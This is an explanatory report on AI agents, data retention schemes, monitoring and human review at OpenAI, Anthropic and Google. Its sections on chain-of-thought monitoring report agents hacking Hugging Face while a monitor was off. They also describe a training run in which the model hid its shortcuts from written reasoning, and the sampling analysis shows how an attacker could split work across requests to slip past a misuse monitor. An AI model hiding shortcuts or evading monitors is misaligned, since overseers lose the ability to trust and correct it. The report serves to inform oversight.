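Since 18 November, eligible Enterprise, education and healthcare workspaces have had dots by default, though administrators can opt out. OpenAI refers healthcare customers to its list of products eligible for use under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A hospital should consult that list before staff connect their mailboxes.

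OpenAI's *Introducing dots* tells users, "You're always in control". The campaign group Privacy International had already examined OpenAI's early use of that claim in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, and warned that the data agents collect could become a target for exploitation. The claim is fair for account holders, who can disconnect an app or pause the dot, but the people who write to them have no settings to change. The UK's privacy regulator announced on 2 December that OpenAI had agreed to voluntary monitoring of dots, but KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* calls the scheme lighter than it sounds.

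### Agents that colleagues share

OpenAI also sells workspace agents, which an employee can set up for colleagues to use. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that change something need human approval by default, but the agent's author can change this setting. The person who relaxes the rule may therefore not be the one who has to explain a bad email the agent sends, whereas the person who sets a dot's rules usually also deals with the results.

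A workspace agent can use attached files, connected apps, files it has generated, and its memory, if enabled. If its author deploys it in a Slack channel, it can also use the channel's context, including messages from colleagues who have never used the agent. Its access depends partly on permissions in the original systems. These permissions give a company a dependable way to limit an agent, because an agent whose account cannot open the payroll folder cannot leak the folder's contents, however the model behaves.

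Someone who has to approve sixty routine emails a day will probably stop reading them, so a company would do better to require approval only for an agent's payments, deletions and messages to new recipients.

### Reading the model's reasoning

An agent's actions may not show why it took them. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this text, known as a chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes questions about influence, such as why a model gave an answer, from questions about process, such as which steps it took. If an agent refunds the wrong customer, its reasoning might reveal that it confused two people with the same surname, which the payment record alone would not show.

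Monitoring an agent's reasoning can also give early warning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity, but the monitor was not running at the time.

Developers usually see less of a model's reasoning than providers do. Showing it carries the risk that competitors will train on it, and Davies and Bearman note that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. *Beyond Training* (2026) recorded what the main companies showed customers in May 2026. OpenAI gave developers only summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, depending on the model, and omitted both by default for Fable and Mythos. Google let customers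 view its models' thinking in its Agent Studio console.

A developer that can't see its agent's full reasoning has more trouble explaining what the agent did. If a customer asks why a travel company's agent refused her refund, the company can produce her email, the policy the agent found and the reply it sent, but may not be able to say which fact decided the matter. A summary of the reasoning helps, but it is also written by a model and may leave out the decisive detail. The model's provider may have a fuller explanation than the company that has to answer the complaint.

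The developer can investigate by rerunning the task on a test system with one fact changed. If the agent grants the refund whenever the email leaves out the customer's age, her age probably influenced the decision. Each version needs several runs, since answers vary. This takes work, but it can be better evidence than the agent's own explanation because it tests the agent's behaviour directly.

### How reliable the reasoning is

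Seeing a model's raw reasoning would not always give a developer an explanation to pass on, because a model can settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification for it. Its reasoning can also become hard to read. OpenAI's report on misbehaving agents put "plain-language interpretations" beside extracts from their reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

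Recent evidence suggests that monitoring written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, although Google still found the model's reasoning legible and informative.

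Written reasoning may become less informative partly as a side effect of technical progress. Davies and Bearman point out that the strongest models can increasingly perform as well with less written reasoning, or none. They add that designs which bypass it altogether could make models more efficient and capable, so competition may push companies towards them. Written reasoning could therefore become less informative even at a company that never penalises what its models write.

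Training mistakes can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), talk of shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

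If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, so anyone who searched the reasoning for talk of shortcuts would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Such talk stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, which supports Google's explanation. The figures do not show how often Gemini hides shortcuts from customers, because they come from a run that was not part of any production model. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists accidental grading of the reasoning among several threats to monitoring, and adds another, training that rewards the wrong behaviour.

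A suspicious passage in the reasoning is therefore worth investigating, but providers still need to check actions, because clean reasoning is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Davies and Bearman recommend that providers publish how much better a monitor performs when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions. That figure would also matter for privacy, since reasoning often repeats what users and their correspondents wrote. If reading the reasoning barely improves detection, providers have little reason to keep it.

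### One email, eleven records

Suppose an employee of the travel company connects a dot to the company's mailbox and booking system. A customer writes to cancel a holiday because her father has had a stroke, and she describes his treatment. The dot finds the booking, drafts a reply, gets the employee's approval, issues the refund and sends the message. The table lists the records such an agent could create or use. The storage terms determine how long each record is kept.

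| Record | What it could hold about the father | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | Everything she wrote | Customer, staff with mailbox access, email companies under their terms |
| Conversation and task history | The text of the email | Employee, employer if it can export logs, OpenAI staff if review rules allow |
| Files and screenshots in the dot's workspace | Copies of the email and draft | Employee, OpenAI staff if review rules allow |
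| Written reasoning | The stroke, as a reason to waive a fee | OpenAI staff if review rules allow; employee may see a summary |
| Input and result of the check before sending | The draft, perhaps with the email | OpenAI's systems, and staff if review rules allow |
| Approval request | The draft | Employee, and anyone who can see her screen |
| Activity record | A short description of the cancellation | Employee, perhaps her employer |
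| ChatGPT memory | That this customer's father is ill | Employee; the dot may use it in later tasks |
| Safety-monitoring record | A risk score, perhaps with the text | OpenAI's systems, and authorised reviewers |
| Booking note and refund | The reason for cancelling | Travel company staff; the payment company sees the refund |
| Sent reply | Any details the dot repeated | Customer, staff with mailbox access, email companies, anyone who receives a forwarded copy |

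An employee answering by hand would have needed only the email, the booking note and the reply. The agent could add the other eight. The father probably does not know any of them exist. If his daughter asks the company to delete her email, removing it from the mailbox may leave several copies of its contents elsewhere.

The company can reduce the number of copies without giving up the agent. It can leave memory off where the product allows, and tell the agent to write "cancelled for personal reasons" in the booking note. Because the agent has to read an email to find out whether it is about health, a simple filter in the company's own mail system could first divert messages containing words such as "hospital" or "diagnosis" to an employee. The filter would miss some emails about health and divert a few harmless ones, such as a question about which hospital is nearest to a hotel, which the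 employee can answer in a minute.

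## Deciding who stores the records and who holds the keys

To find patterns across several weeks, a provider needs a record of what customers wrote, but it doesn't have to store that record on its servers. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced schemes that let business customers store the record themselves and hold an encryption key, though the provider's software still reads the text.

### How the rules changed in 2026

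On 9 June, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days whenever a business used one of its Covered Models, at that time Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule affected only customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic already kept everyone else's text. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* told clients that the rule overrode their existing zero-retention agreements. Anthropic applies retention to each workspace separately, so a company could limit the effect. For example, a bank could use Fable for its public website in one workspace and keep client files in another, with ZDR and a less capable model.

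Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 at all, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning with puzzles it keeps secret so that models can't learn the answers in advance, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5. The foundation has to send some of these puzzles to providers' APIs, and it requires a ZDR agreement from every provider it tests. It offered to publish results for Fable 5 if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Anthropic had said it would not train on the retained text, but the foundation could not verify this from outside. Fable 5 evidently got a score later, since The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compared it with the other two models on ARC-AGI-3, one of the foundation's benchmarks.

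Anthropic knew the rule could drive customers away. In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, the company worried about the effect on its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". About a week later, on 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR on its most capable models and previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a way to look for patterns in text that the customer stores. News that Anthropic would soften its rule leaked the next day. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which also lets customers store the text.

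Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 customers and a security group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable. Large companies therefore got a rule changed within three months, but neither scheme helped people with personal subscriptions. Axios noted that OpenAI's scheme excludes even paid consumer plans.

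Both schemes are now available to some businesses. OpenAI began rolling out PSP to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective. EFS entered public beta in late November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (Europa Press, 2026) described the customers who received it as the first. Anthropic still offers eligible organisations temporary ZDR on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 but may change or withdraw it.

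### The options compared

The table shows where each arrangement leaves the text of prompts and answers. Automated screening applies in every row.

| Arrangement | Where the text is kept | How long | Who holds the keys | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans | Anthropic | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged | Anthropic | Approved staff, if flagged |
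| OpenAI standard API logs | OpenAI | Up to 30 days; longer for legal reasons or to prevent harm | OpenAI | OpenAI's safety reviewers |
| OpenAI Modified Abuse Monitoring | Not in the abuse log, but some features store it at OpenAI | Depends on the feature | OpenAI | No safety reviewers, with rare exceptions for images and files |
| OpenAI ZDR | Nowhere, if the customer uses only eligible features | Temporary technical copies, up to 24 hours | OpenAI, for those copies | No one, except for suspected child abuse images |
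| OpenAI ZDR with PSP | Customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage | 30 days | OpenAI, and the customer if it adds a key | Customer's staff; OpenAI's only if the customer shares it |
| OpenAI Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI, encrypted | Normally up to 30 days | Customer, under OpenAI's August plan | OpenAI's staff, if the law requires it |
| OpenAI Safety Retention | OpenAI, flagged text only | No stated limit | OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers |
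| Anthropic Covered Model retention | Anthropic, or a cloud reseller | 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged | Whoever stores it; eligible customers can add a key | Approved reviewers, if flagged |
| Anthropic EFS | Customer's cloud account | 30 days | Customer, if it chooses | Customer's staff |

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company can keep flagged chats from ordinary business customers for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven, the same limits as for consumers. If a consumer lets Anthropic train on their chats, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company can also keep data longer, storing a version without identifying details for up to five years. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not remove it from a model that Anthropic has already trained.

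Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR both keep customers' text out of OpenAI's abuse monitoring log, but only ZDR also changes how some features store data. For example, OpenAI by default stores answers from its main API, the Responses API, for at least 30 days so that software can retrieve them. ZDR turns this storage off automatically, but under Modified Abuse Monitoring it stays on unless the developer turns it off.

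ZDR does not cover every feature, however. If the letter tool sends a day's letters to OpenAI's batch service for overnight processing, OpenAI may store them until someone deletes them. The same applies to uploaded files and saved conversations. Features that ZDR covers can still leave temporary copies. OpenAI may hold a processed form of a prompt for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating work if the same text arrives again. It also stores answers for about ten minutes when the model generates them in the background. If the model calls an outside service, that service's retention rules apply.

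OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR. Its terms let it make a model ineligible for one customer at a time, after giving written notice, whereas Anthropic withdrew ZDR for everyone who used certain models. Under Private Retention, OpenAI then stores encrypted text for automated review. Under Safety Retention, which it may impose to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff can read whatever the classifiers flag. A customer that depends on ZDR should ask how much notice it would get, and whether it could switch models in that time.

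### How Private Safety Processing works

When OpenAI previewed PSP in August, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* objected that technical details of both companies' schemes were scarce. OpenAI has since published a setup guide and a white paper on PSP. As Convective summarises the guide, together with OpenAI's own announcement, the version with customer storage works as follows:

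1. Classifiers check each request as it arrives, as they do under ordinary ZDR.
2. If a classifier refers an exchange for further review, or a sampling rule picks it, OpenAI's system encrypts the prompt and answer.
3. The system writes the encrypted record to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, with an expiry date 30 days later. OpenAI keeps an index entry that shows where the record is.
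4. Automated systems examine related records together and look for patterns.
5. If they find a risk, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity.
6. OpenAI decides whether to act. The customer can investigate using its own records, and may send OpenAI some of the text if it wants to appeal.

The customer may not delete the records early, so its own deletion rules have to allow for the 30 days.

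Because the system records only some exchanges, it stores much less private text than a rule that keeps everything. It may also miss more. Suppose it sampled 5% of ordinary requests, and an attacker split a job into 20 requests that looked harmless to every classifier. The record would contain one of the 20 on average. The chance that it contained at least two, the minimum for a comparison, would be:

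P = 1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.26

With the illustrative figure of 5%, the system would have nothing to compare about three times in four. OpenAI can improve these odds by sampling more or by making the first classifiers more sensitive, but either change would record more innocent text.

In the version called Private Retention, OpenAI stores the records. When it previewed PSP, OpenAI said that customers would control the keys to records on its servers and that its staff would have no copy of the keys. Its current terms for Private Retention say that the logs are encrypted and that staff will not read them "unless required by applicable law". A buyer should ask whether OpenAI can obtain a working key in that case or would need the customer's help.

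### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

A customer that joins EFS can store its prompts and answers in its own account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under its own keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. They send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate.

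A customer can choose any combination of its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review. If it moves the records to its own cloud account but does not choose fully automated review, Anthropic's staff may presumably still look at flagged exchanges. The customer should check all three settings before telling its clients that no outsider can read their files.

Early accounts differed on how long customers must keep the records. The Stack reported that customers could apply their own retention policies, while *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* predicted that the 30-day requirement would remain. The second account seems more likely, because the monitor would have little to compare if a customer deleted everything after a day.

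Sending flags to the customer works well if the customer is the victim. A bank whose key has been stolen can cancel it within minutes, and its security team will know whether a strange burst of activity at midnight came from a thief or a scheduled job. But if the customer is a front company trying to develop malware, the flag warns it that its activity has been noticed. Anthropic's checks on who may join should exclude most such companies, and its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems apply even to customers with temporary ZDR. Vetting the direct customer may not be enough, though, because the virology platform that Anthropic banned in May had continued to reach Claude through zero-retention partners. OpenAI is better placed to deal with a dishonest customer because it receives a category and severity for each alert, though it must act without seeing the evidence.

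### Can the provider read the records?

In its launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promised that EFS gives customers "complete privacy", the same as ZDR. This is true with respect to Anthropic's staff, who have no stored text to read in either case, but wrong with respect to thieves who break into a customer's cloud account. A thief who broke into a hospital's account a week after the hospital used a model might find a month of patients' letters with EFS, whereas plain ZDR would have left no text there to steal.

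*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* also distinguishes a promise that employees cannot see the text from a promise that the company's systems cannot. Software must decrypt encrypted text before it can search it for a plot. The readable text therefore sits in some computer's memory during the scan, and whoever controls the software decides what it does with the text.

It is not entirely clear where EFS's software runs. Sholto Douglas, of Anthropic's technical staff, described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you", which could mean it runs inside the customer's account. A security chief at Wells Fargo, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, said Anthropic operates the detection while the bank keeps custody of its logs. Anthropic warns customers that they may have to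 pay egress fees, which cloud companies charge when data leaves their network. This suggests at least some records are scanned elsewhere.

Customer-managed keys give the customer some control over who can read the records. In the usual design, software encrypts each record with its own key, then encrypts that key with a master key that stays in the customer's key service. To read a record, the monitoring software needs the service to decrypt that record's key. The service checks that the software has permission and logs the request. Convective explains that OpenAI's own key cannot open a PSP record alone when a customer-managed key is in place. OpenAI supports key services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft for its API, although some features stop working when a customer turns on customer-managed keys.

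The customer can withdraw permission at any time, for example after hearing of a breach at the provider, and the provider immediately loses the ability to read any stored record. Withdrawing permission does not recall text that software has already decrypted. It also stops the monitoring, so the provider might cut off the customer's access to the model. The customer can also use the log of requests to spot unusual activity. If the monitor normally opens 500 records a day and one night opens 600,000, the customer can ask why.

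A customer that does not trust the provider's software with readable text should not send it any, even under ZDR. For everyone else, PSP and EFS add a second reading and a record that lasts for weeks. This adds risk compared with plain ZDR, but much less than letting the provider hold the record and its staff open it.

### What secure hardware would add

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner cannot inspect. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment. The chip can also produce a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded, and checking this fingerprint from a distance is called remote attestation. Together, they could turn a promise about the scanning software into something a customer can test:

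1. The provider publishes the scanning program or lets an auditor examine it, and someone records its fingerprint.
2. The chip loads the program into the sealed area and signs a fingerprint of what it loaded.
3. The customer's key service compares the two fingerprints and checks that the signature came from a genuine chip.
4. If they match, the service releases the key to that sealed area only.
5. The program decrypts the records, looks for patterns and lets out only a category and a severity.

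If the provider altered the program to copy prompts, its fingerprint would change and the customer's service would refuse to release the key. With 16 categories and four levels of severity, each alert could take one of 64 values, or six bits of information, which is too little to leak a patient's letter in a single alert. An alert could still reveal that a hospital's staff had asked a worrying question about a pathogen, for example.

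Companies already use this approach. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that handles messages for AI features inside a trusted execution environment. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system closer to monitoring. A language model sorts people's use of AI features into categories inside secure hardware, and the system adds random noise to the totals before anyone sees them. Because the noise hides each person's contribution, the system suits research into how people use a product but would not help a provider find an account used to plan an attack.

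Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to read the program and decide whether it is safe. Google Research also acknowledges that current secure hardware has known weaknesses. Independent reviews help, but they may not cover the whole system. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days examining Private AI Compute, Google's secure system for running AI models, but its review excluded the underlying platform that uses AMD's secure processors. Providers also change their classifiers often, as Anthropic did twice for Fable 5 within three months of its launch. Each change would produce a new fingerprint, so the customer would have to approve every update or trust someone else to do so.

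When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their schemes, both described where the text would be stored, who would hold the keys and which people could read it, but neither offered attestation. OpenAI has shown interest in attestation, though. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that encryption and attestation can support strong safety checks without routine human access. Tetali calls the field an open area of exploration and lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved problems. Until a provider lets customers verify the scanning program, they have to trust the provider's account of what the program does with their text.

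### Where cloud resellers keep the text

Businesses that buy Claude through a cloud company face different terms, and advice from June may be out of date because AWS has changed its rules for Fable 5. Amazon sells Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS, which are easy to confuse. Under Anthropic's current rules, retained text from Bedrock stays with AWS, while Anthropic handles retained text from Claude Platform on AWS as it does for its direct customers. A hospital that chose Amazon to keep its letters away from Anthropic would need Bedrock.

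For customers on Google Cloud, the retained text stays there. On Microsoft Foundry, a customer with ZDR has to create a separate Azure subscription to use a Covered Model. Anthropic doesn't specify in its Foundry instructions who then stores the text, so a buyer should get the answer in writing.

AWS stores Claude Code's records when a programmer signs in through Bedrock, and Anthropic stores them when the programmer signs in through Anthropic's API. Anthropic plans to offer equivalent EFS controls on all three clouds, which should make the choice of reseller matter less.

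### What moves to the customer

Customers who store the records also have to look after them. In August, an analyst at Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said that Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Two weeks later, Anthropic had moved close to OpenAI's position. The analyst also warned that zero retention only moves the burden of investigating elsewhere. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, reported that customers in the EFS beta investigate alerts internally.

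Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storing the records, for each read and write, and for moving data out of the cloud. These bills are likely to be small for ordinary text. The table uses illustrative prices and volumes to compare a hospital that sends 20,000 requests a day and gets 60 alerts a month with a small software firm that sends 1,000 requests a day and gets three alerts a month. In both cases, each exchange takes up 50 kilobytes, the monitor reads each record ten times from outside the cloud, and an alert takes 45 minutes to investigate at $60 an hour.

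| Monthly cost | Hospital | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | $0.69 | $0.03 |
| Reads and writes | $5.40 | $0.27 |
| Egress | $27.00 | $1.35 |
| Investigating alerts | $2,700 | $135 |

Staff time costs far more than the cloud in both cases. The cloud bill could still grow quickly if the customer uses agents, because an agent may resend its whole history with every step. If the hospital's average exchange grew to two megabytes, its cloud bill would rise from about $33 to about $1,100 a month, nearly all of it for egress. Running the monitor in the same cloud region as the records could avoid most of that charge.

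Setting up the storage, keys and deletion rules might take either organisation 40 hours, or $2,400 at the same rate. That would be a very small expense for the hospital, but it would equal almost 18 months of the firm's spending on investigating alerts.

#### A hospital

The hospital should first ask whether it needs a Covered Model to summarise letters. Anthropic's rule does not apply to its other models, so with a ZDR agreement the hospital could use Claude Opus 5.5 and leave no monitoring record anywhere. If tests show that this cheaper model summarises letters well enough, using it is the most private choice and the least work.

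If the hospital does need a stronger model, perhaps for difficult diagnoses, EFS or ZDR with PSP would suit it, because it already has a security team, a cloud account and staff with permission to see patients' records. EFS lets those staff check a flag themselves, so a stranger doesn't have to review a letter about a rare infection. But this would create a new store of sensitive text that the hospital's own employees might misuse. The hospital should let only a few people open the records, keep its IT administrators from approving their own access, and add the store to its procedures for patients who ask to see or delete their data.

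Under US health privacy law, a hospital also needs a special agreement with a company that handles patient data for it. OpenAI allows customers who have signed its version to process this data even under Private Retention or Safety Retention, but only through certain parts of its API. The agreement doesn't cover live web search, so an AI assistant that looks up a patient's symptoms online for a doctor could break the rules even if the hospital has set up its storage carefully.

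The hospital should also plan for a dispute. Under PSP, OpenAI might restrict the hospital's access because of an alert that it cannot examine. To show that the alert was wrong, the hospital might have to send OpenAI the patient's letter, which it set up the scheme to avoid. It could decide in advance who may approve such a disclosure, and have a way to remove names first.

#### A small software firm

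The firm that makes the letter tool has fewer choices. Anthropic's temporary ZDR on Fable covers customers' own internal applications, but the firm sells its product to clinics. Anthropic lets certain products pass ZDR on to their business customers, but the firm would first have to agree on terms. OpenAI has to approve each customer for ZDR and holds approved customers responsible for making sure their users follow its rules.

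Even if the firm could join EFS, it might not want to. The firm, not the clinic, would be the "customer" that stores the records, so it would hold a month of letters from every clinic in its own cloud account. Its staff would have to open some of them to investigate flags. A clinic might dislike two programmers being able to read its letters, even if it was glad that Anthropic could not. The firm could give each clinic separate storage and a separate key, and pass flags on to the clinic, but that would multiply the setup work.

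A simpler plan is to use a model that does not require retention, apply for zero data retention (ZDR), and avoid the features that store text. If the firm cannot get ZDR, it should remove patients' names and addresses before sending a letter and put them back in the summary. This will sometimes miss a name, and an unusual illness can identify someone in a small town, but the provider's record would still reveal much less if anyone opened it. The firm should also tell clinics that the provider keeps text for up to 30 days, and longer in some cases, so that each clinic can decide which letters to leave out.

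## When people read conversations and when police are told

Companies scan every conversation with software and have people read a few, mainly to investigate suspected misuse and to improve their models. Users can usually opt out of human review for model improvement, but they can't opt out of safety review.

### From a flag to a human reader

Some business customers had zero data retention until Anthropic's Covered Models required them to give it up. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read these customers' stored conversations, but a small set of approved reviewers can open one if an automated system flags it for potential harm. Harvey's *Extended AI Features*, written for the law firms that use Harvey's AI tools, adds that the reviewers' software stops them from exporting, copying or downloading what they see. A reviewer could still remember a name or photograph the screen.

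Anthropic records each access in a log that reviewers cannot suppress or change. A common way to build such a log is to store a fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so that editing or deleting an entry creates a detectable mismatch. The log deters snooping only if someone checks it. Anthropic offers eligible organisations "access transparency" logs, which should let a hospital ask why someone opened a patient's letter when there had been no alert.

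OpenAI has broader rules for ChatGPT's consumer users. Authorised staff and outside contractors may open conversations to investigate abuse or a security incident, answer a support request, handle a legal matter or improve OpenAI's models. OpenAI monitors and logs all access, and staff must complete security and privacy training first.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that human reviewers, some from outside companies, read a subset of chats to improve Google's services and enforce its rules. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to those companies. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history.

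Removing the account name works well when a reviewer only has to rate an answer. In a safety investigation, someone eventually has to identify the account so that the company can suspend or report the user.

### Project Lily

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies (Cox, 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'*). Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the users' prompts. The contractors were helping to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and to stop it presenting itself as human.

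Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reported from the documents that contractors check whether a reply answers the question and look for condescension, emojis and "AI-speak". The guidelines allow ChatGPT to write "I found some information" but not "I know what that's like". One reviewer, whose job reportedly paid more than $50 an hour, called the work "very rote" and complained that the instructions kept changing and often conflicted.

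The project is separate from the teams that look for threats and self-harm. A contractor assessing the tone of ChatGPT's answer may therefore read a desperate message, so any company that runs such a programme needs a quick way for contractors to pass these messages on.

The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information before they read the conversations. But Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reported that a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user appears above the prompt, sometimes including what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. Such a summary can identify someone even when no single conversation would, because it combines details from many conversations.

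#### What the privacy filter can miss

OpenAI removes personal details with a model called Privacy Filter. OpenAI reports that the public version finds about 98% of the personal details in a standard test. However, OpenAI uses a modified version internally, and the test did not include Project Lily's conversations, so the figure does not show how well the filter worked on them.

Even 98% would leave many conversations with something personal in them. If a conversation contains ten details, and the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is:

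P = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

Nearly one in five such conversations would reach a reviewer with a detail still visible.

The public version of the filter looks for eight kinds of information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. It does not look for illnesses, jobs or family quarrels. If the only vet on a small island wrote about her husband's arrest, a reviewer might work out who she was even if the filter worked perfectly. OpenAI warns that the filter is "not an anonymization tool", and it acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can get through.

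#### What users had been told

Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably did not know a contractor might read their chats. According to Constantin, 404 Media asked OpenAI to show where it tells users this. OpenAI did not answer before publication but afterwards pointed to a help page.

OpenAI had disclosed by June that people might read ChatGPT conversations to improve its models. But that month, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, which looks like the obvious place to check, did not mention human readers. The disclosure was also vague about scale, since few people would take "trusted service providers" to mean hundreds of contractors. Constantin argues that EU law required OpenAI to tell users when it collected their conversations, whether or not a contractor could identify the users.

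Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses human review to improve its models, the company told 404 Media. Constantin reported that the review covers users who have switched on the relevant setting, and that Anthropic removes account identifiers beforehand.

ChatGPT users can keep their chats out of model training by changing a setting or using temporary chats. Gemini users can turn off Keep Activity. Rating an answer can partly undo these opt-outs. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may use the whole conversation for training. When a Gemini user gives feedback, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of chats. Someone who asked Gemini about a divorce in the morning and rated a recipe in the afternoon could send both chats to reviewers.

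### Suspected images of child abuse

OpenAI keeps and reviews suspected child sexual abuse images even under zero data retention. US federal law requires online services that become aware of apparent abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports on to police. The law does not require companies to search for such material, but they must report any they find.

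A suspected image of child sexual abuse is a stronger reason to override a privacy agreement than most flags. Having such an image is a crime in itself, whereas a violent paragraph may come from a novel. A human reviewer can also prevent a terrible mistake, because software may confuse a medical photograph with abuse. If the letter tool accepted pictures, a children's clinic might upload one of a rash, and someone at OpenAI might see it. The clinic should therefore not promise parents that nobody outside the clinic will see their photos.

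### Threats and suicide risk

OpenAI's threshold for telling police about a user is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. A conversation rarely provides clear evidence that a risk is both imminent and credible. Someone may describe an attack in detail without naming a date or a real target, or make a specific threat without the means to carry it out.

OpenAI has treated suicide differently. In August 2025, it said it was not referring self-harm cases to police, because conversations with ChatGPT are unusually private. It trained the model to direct people to crisis lines instead. The next month, it announced an exception for users under 18. It would try to contact their parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. An error in estimating a user's age could therefore affect whether anyone outside the company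 hears about a crisis.

There is a good reason to treat threats against others differently from suicide risk. A potential victim of violence cannot protect themselves from a threat they don't know about. In a suicide case, the company invades the privacy of the same person it hopes to protect, and a police visit may discourage them from confiding in anyone again. But this reasoning is little comfort to a family who learn after their son's suicide that he had told a chatbot about his plans.

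Deciding who should act is harder when someone uses a developer's product. A provider that receives only a scrambled user identifier cannot give the police a name, though the developer may be able to. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, flags go to the customer's own staff. TechRadar quoted Anthropic as saying that many customers wanted the reviewer to be "one of their own". Those customers may also have to decide whether to call the police. A company that builds a counselling app should choose who will make that decision, including overnight, before it launches the app.

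### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local secondary school before killing herself, according to DW.

OpenAI had found her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and credited both "automated tools and human investigations", according to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that her conversations had described violent scenarios and that employees discussed whether to tell the authorities. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided that her activity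 did not meet its threshold for doing so. The company banned the account without alerting anyone.

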